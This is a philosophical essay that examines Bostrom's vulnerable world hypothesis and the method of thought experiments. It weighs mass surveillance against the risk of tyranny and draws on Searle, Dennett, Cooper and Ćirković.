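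Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to the idea that invention is like drawing balls blindly from an urn. He wants researchers to map the space of possible technologies and find the black balls before anyone draws them, much as a good mechanic knows which parts of a car are likely to fail. Bostrom partly allows for this. He suggests giving the balls textures that hint at their colour, and he recommends speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. But publishing such a map could be dangerous too. According to Nielsen, early warnings about AI seem to have inspired several founders of the leading AI companies.

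### Turning the knobs

In *An Introduction to Intuition Pumps*, Dennett advises readers to "twiddle all the knobs" of an intuition pump to test it. He credits the idea to Douglas Hofstadter, with whom he edited a book of such stories. Their main example is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols. His answers convince people outside that they are talking to a Chinese speaker, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle concludes that a computer wouldn't understand Chinese merely by running such a program.

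Hofstadter and Dennett's reflections on *Minds, Brains and Programs* (1981) describe five details of this story that can be varied: what the simulation is made of, how closely it copies a brain, how big it is, who does the work, and how fast. John Haugeland changed several of them. In his version, a woman's brain cells can no longer signal to each other, but a tiny demon leaps from cell to cell and passes on every signal in time. Like the man in the room, the demon needn't understand what is being said. This time, though, Searle accepted that the woman understands, because, he said, her neurons still had "the right causal powers".

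Hofstadter and Dennett take this as a sign that the size and slowness of the man in the room had been swaying readers. Searle can consistently reply that only the material matters and that the woman's brain is made of the right stuff. Varying the story's details doesn't refute him, but it shows that his conclusion rests on a claim about brains that the story doesn't support. In a passage quoted in *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, Hofstadter and Dennett advise mistrusting a conclusion if the intuition behind it comes from the story's oversimplifications.

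Bostrom varies some of the details of his own thought experiment. If one person could make a hydrogen bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, civilization would clearly be vulnerable. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear device, most cities might survive. But if the same five could spend that year making a germ that kills billions, civilization would be vulnerable again. The conclusion therefore depends much more on how much damage each attack does and how many people could carry one out than on the glass and the battery.

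The outcome also depends on how many people would want to cause mass destruction. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people today. If the figure were one in a billion, there would be eight. If each of them destroyed a city, the result would be horrific but probably not devastation by his definition, though a single person with the right germ might cause devastation.

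Bostrom estimates that making people kinder, enough to halve the apocalyptic residual, would cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a black ball would require. Suppose that 10,000 people are willing to attack and that the number needed is equally likely to fall in each of four ranges: 1 to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and 1,000 to 10,000. If the probability is spread in the same way within each range, 5,000 willing people would still be enough about 92% of the time.

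The remaining adjustable assumptions concern Bostrom's remedy. In a vignette called "High-tech Panopticon", everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI analyzes the footage and alerts "freedom officers", who can question the wearer or send the police. At Bostrom's illustrative price of $140 per person a year, the system would cost a little over $1 trillion annually.

Suppose 8,000 people each try to destroy a city. If a system stops 99% of them, 80 cities are still destroyed, and if it stops 99.9%, eight are. If each of the 8,000 instead had a germ that could devastate civilization by itself, the system could miss no more than about one attempt in 76,000 to have a 90% chance of stopping them all. Bostrom says that the policing must be extremely reliable, but the vignette only makes such policing easy to imagine and gives no reason to think a real police force could manage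 it.

### A friendlier world and a worse government

Nielsen's "Friendly World Hypothesis", roughly the opposite of Bostrom's hypothesis, is that it's extremely unlikely that any technology will make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. A story in which people go on inventing things for a thousand years and every really dangerous invention needs a huge factory would be dull, but it would be just as coherent as Bostrom's, so coherence gives no reason to prefer either.

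A different opposite story keeps the black ball and changes what the guards do:

*In 2034, a biologist discovers an easy way to make a deadly virus, and every government fits its citizens with cameras. In the first year, the officers who watch the pictures stop three attacks. In the fourth, a president tells them to watch the opposition too. Nobody can organise a protest, because the police arrive before the second protester does. An engineer whose father has died in prison decides that a species that lives like this doesn't deserve to survive. She repairs the cameras for a living, and she knows which corridor they can't see.*

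Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the people who would destroy civilization, so creeping surveillance could produce the attackers it is meant to catch. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth.

He cites scholars who have written about the morbid side of totalitarian ideology, but he takes the effect itself from the novel, whose portrayal he calls "deep, disturbing, and persuasive". A persuasive portrayal doesn't show how often the effect occurs. In the same novel, Ye's main ally is an American billionaire whom radical environmentalism has turned against humanity.

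The effect would also have to be very large to make good surveillance backfire. If cameras stop 99% of attacks, the number of attackers has to grow a hundredfold for as many attacks to succeed as without cameras. If cameras stop only half, the number has to double.

The president in the story is a more serious problem, because he can abuse the system even if the number of attackers never changes. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* argues against worldwide surveillance partly because it could help a totalitarian regime stay in power permanently, though its author admits to not being very confident. Bostrom also worries about this, and notes that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow experiments that could reveal a better way.

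Bostrom's vignette and the story of the engineer can include the same virus and the same cameras, but they differ in whether the people who control the cameras use them only for their intended purpose. To decide between them, a reader needs evidence about institutions rather than more examples of dangerous inventions.

### What real institutions have done

Bostrom's main historical evidence is the Cold War. At its peak, the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads. All sides accepted the danger was real, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. This supports his claim that governments can't be relied on to solve even an obvious coordination problem.

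The same history also includes more encouraging facts, some of which Bostrom reports. When he wrote, no one had used a nuclear weapon in war for 73 years. Only nine states had any, partly because of treaties, and no terrorist group is believed ever to have had one. The world managed this while semi-anarchic, though it may also have been lucky. Bostrom cites an estimate that the chance of avoiding a nuclear war between the superpowers was below 50%.

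How well the Cold War predicts other cases depends on why disarmament stalled. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (2025) argues that disarmament threatens how nuclear powers see themselves. If that's the main reason, the Cold War is a poor guide to a recipe anyone could follow in a kitchen, because no government would take pride in it. It might be a better guide to superintelligence, which a government could well see as a mark of greatness.

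Bostrom mentions a race to superintelligence as a possible vulnerability. Putting cameras on ordinary citizens would do little about such a race, because the dangerous parties would be companies and governments. He even thinks better domestic surveillance could make conflict between states worse. Anyone who applies his hypothesis to an AI race therefore has to rely mainly on the case for global governance. They can't use the story of the easy bomb as support, because the danger in that story comes from individuals.

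There is less evidence about whether the watchers would abuse their power. Nielsen contrasts the East German secret police with Apple, Google, Microsoft and the NSA, and is surprised by how little harm these four seem to have done with all they know. But Apple can't put anyone in prison, so its record is weak evidence of how a government that can would act. Nielsen suggests trying to design surveillance with very strong guarantees of liberty. Bostrom proposes requiring permission from several independent bodies before the system operates, but nobody has tried this on anything like a whole population.

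Someone could test the monitoring system in a few biology laboratories, where Bostrom suggests tightening oversight anyway. One team would try to smuggle out a harmless sample, and another would try to obtain the staff's private messages without permission. If the system failed to stop either team, it would be reckless to extend it to eight billion people. Success would be less informative, because a president would have little to gain from abusing a system that covered only a few laboratories.

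### How far to move

The easy bomb story shows a reader who had assumed that mass destruction must always be expensive that it might not be. Nielsen adds that enough electricity to match the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000, so the price of nuclear weapons depends on the difficulty of releasing the energy. That reader should take the possibility of a black ball much more seriously. But a philosopher could have written the story whether or not the urn contains a black ball, so the story's likelihood ratio for the hypothesis that it does is close to 1.

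As Bostrom says, the case for surveillance depends on how likely the hypothesis is. Suppose a reader puts it at 10% and thinks that, if it's true, worldwide surveillance would cut the chance of devastation from 90% to 40%. Surveillance would then reduce the overall chance of devastation by 5 percentage points (10% of 50). If she considers permanent tyranny as bad as devastation, she should oppose the system once she thinks it brings more than a 5% chance of tyranny. If she puts the hypothesis at 30%, the threshold rises to 15%. These numbers are invented, and the real ones can't be estimated from the urn or the easy bomb. Until there is better evidence about institutions, Bostrom's stories justify studying surveillance and testing it on a small scale, but not fitting everyone with a tag.

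### When the procedure goes wrong

A story can include an impossible stipulation without building in its conclusion. The easy bomb is physically impossible, since glass and a battery can't make one. But the story challenges the claim that present institutions must be able to cope with whatever people invent, which is the kind of claim Sorensen, in *Precis of Thought Experiments*, calls a necessity. The physics only has to make destruction easy, so that readers can ask what governments would do next.

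The philosopher Rachel Cooper defends impossible cases by comparing them to computer simulations. Physicists can simulate a universe with stronger gravity, and it's no objection that real gravity is weaker. When Einstein imagined running alongside a beam of light, it didn't matter that his shoes would have burned up. Cases that test a moral principle can also be unrealistic about people. Cooper imagines someone under torture who could end the pain by pressing a button that kills everyone. Many people would press it, but the case is about what a calm and good person would judge to be right.

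In a passage quoted in *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, Dennett says that a thought experiment becomes less useful the further it departs from reality, and he mocks philosophers who ask whether a cow could give birth to a shark. His rule is sensible for claims about what will happen, but too strict for a case like the easy bomb. Nielsen has also sketched a more realistic black ball. On a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, fire would be almost unknown until someone learned enough chemistry to start one, and it might then burn everything. He has made only basic checks of the chemistry. If it works, the laws of nature allow black balls in at least some places.

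Cooper's account of how thought experiments fail gives critics a better test than whether the story is realistic. She thinks they can fail in two ways, one of which is that the person imagining the scenario can't answer its "what if" questions correctly. Bernard Williams asked what would happen if people split like amoebas, and Cooper replies that we have no idea, even about whether each half would have one leg and fall over. She says people are more likely to make mistakes when they rely on a vague sense of how things work than when they apply explicit laws. Readers of Bostrom's story can easily imagine the bomb going off, but nobody has a law that predicts what voters would accept after the third city.

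The other failure is to misjudge whether the imagined world is consistent. If one person in a million would destroy civilization, and Bostrom's Panopticon employs eight million officers, then about eight of the officers would too, unless recruiters can spot such people. Those eight would see the recipe whenever they caught someone using it. Bostrom says that AI and human supervisors closely monitor the officers, so the story isn't contradictory. But the system's safety then depends on the supervisors, about whom he says very little.

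Rewriting a story as premises can also lose something. Cooper argues against Norton that some thought experiments don't reduce to a list of statements. David Hume asked whether someone could imagine a shade of blue they had never seen, and the way to find out is to try. In *Intuition Pumps*, Dennett told Brockman (1996) that philosophy's great thought experiments are stories rather than arguments and structure how people think about a problem.

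The premises in the table above omit Szilard's dilemma, although it may be the most useful part of Bostrom's story for anyone planning a secret halt to AI. To catch such omissions, a reader can return to the story after listing its premises and ask what she learned from it that she couldn't have learned from the list. She should add whatever she can put into words as a premise and test it like the rest. Anything she can't put into words may still be something she learned, or it may only be an emotional response to the story.

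The reader should also ask the author to check the list. Searle wrote that the man in his room worked with "bits of paper". Hofstadter attacked the story for making the program look small, but misquoted the phrase as "a few slips". Searle protested furiously that the change misrepresented his argument. Dennett answered that if so small a change could make the thought experiment fail, that proved Hofstadter's point.
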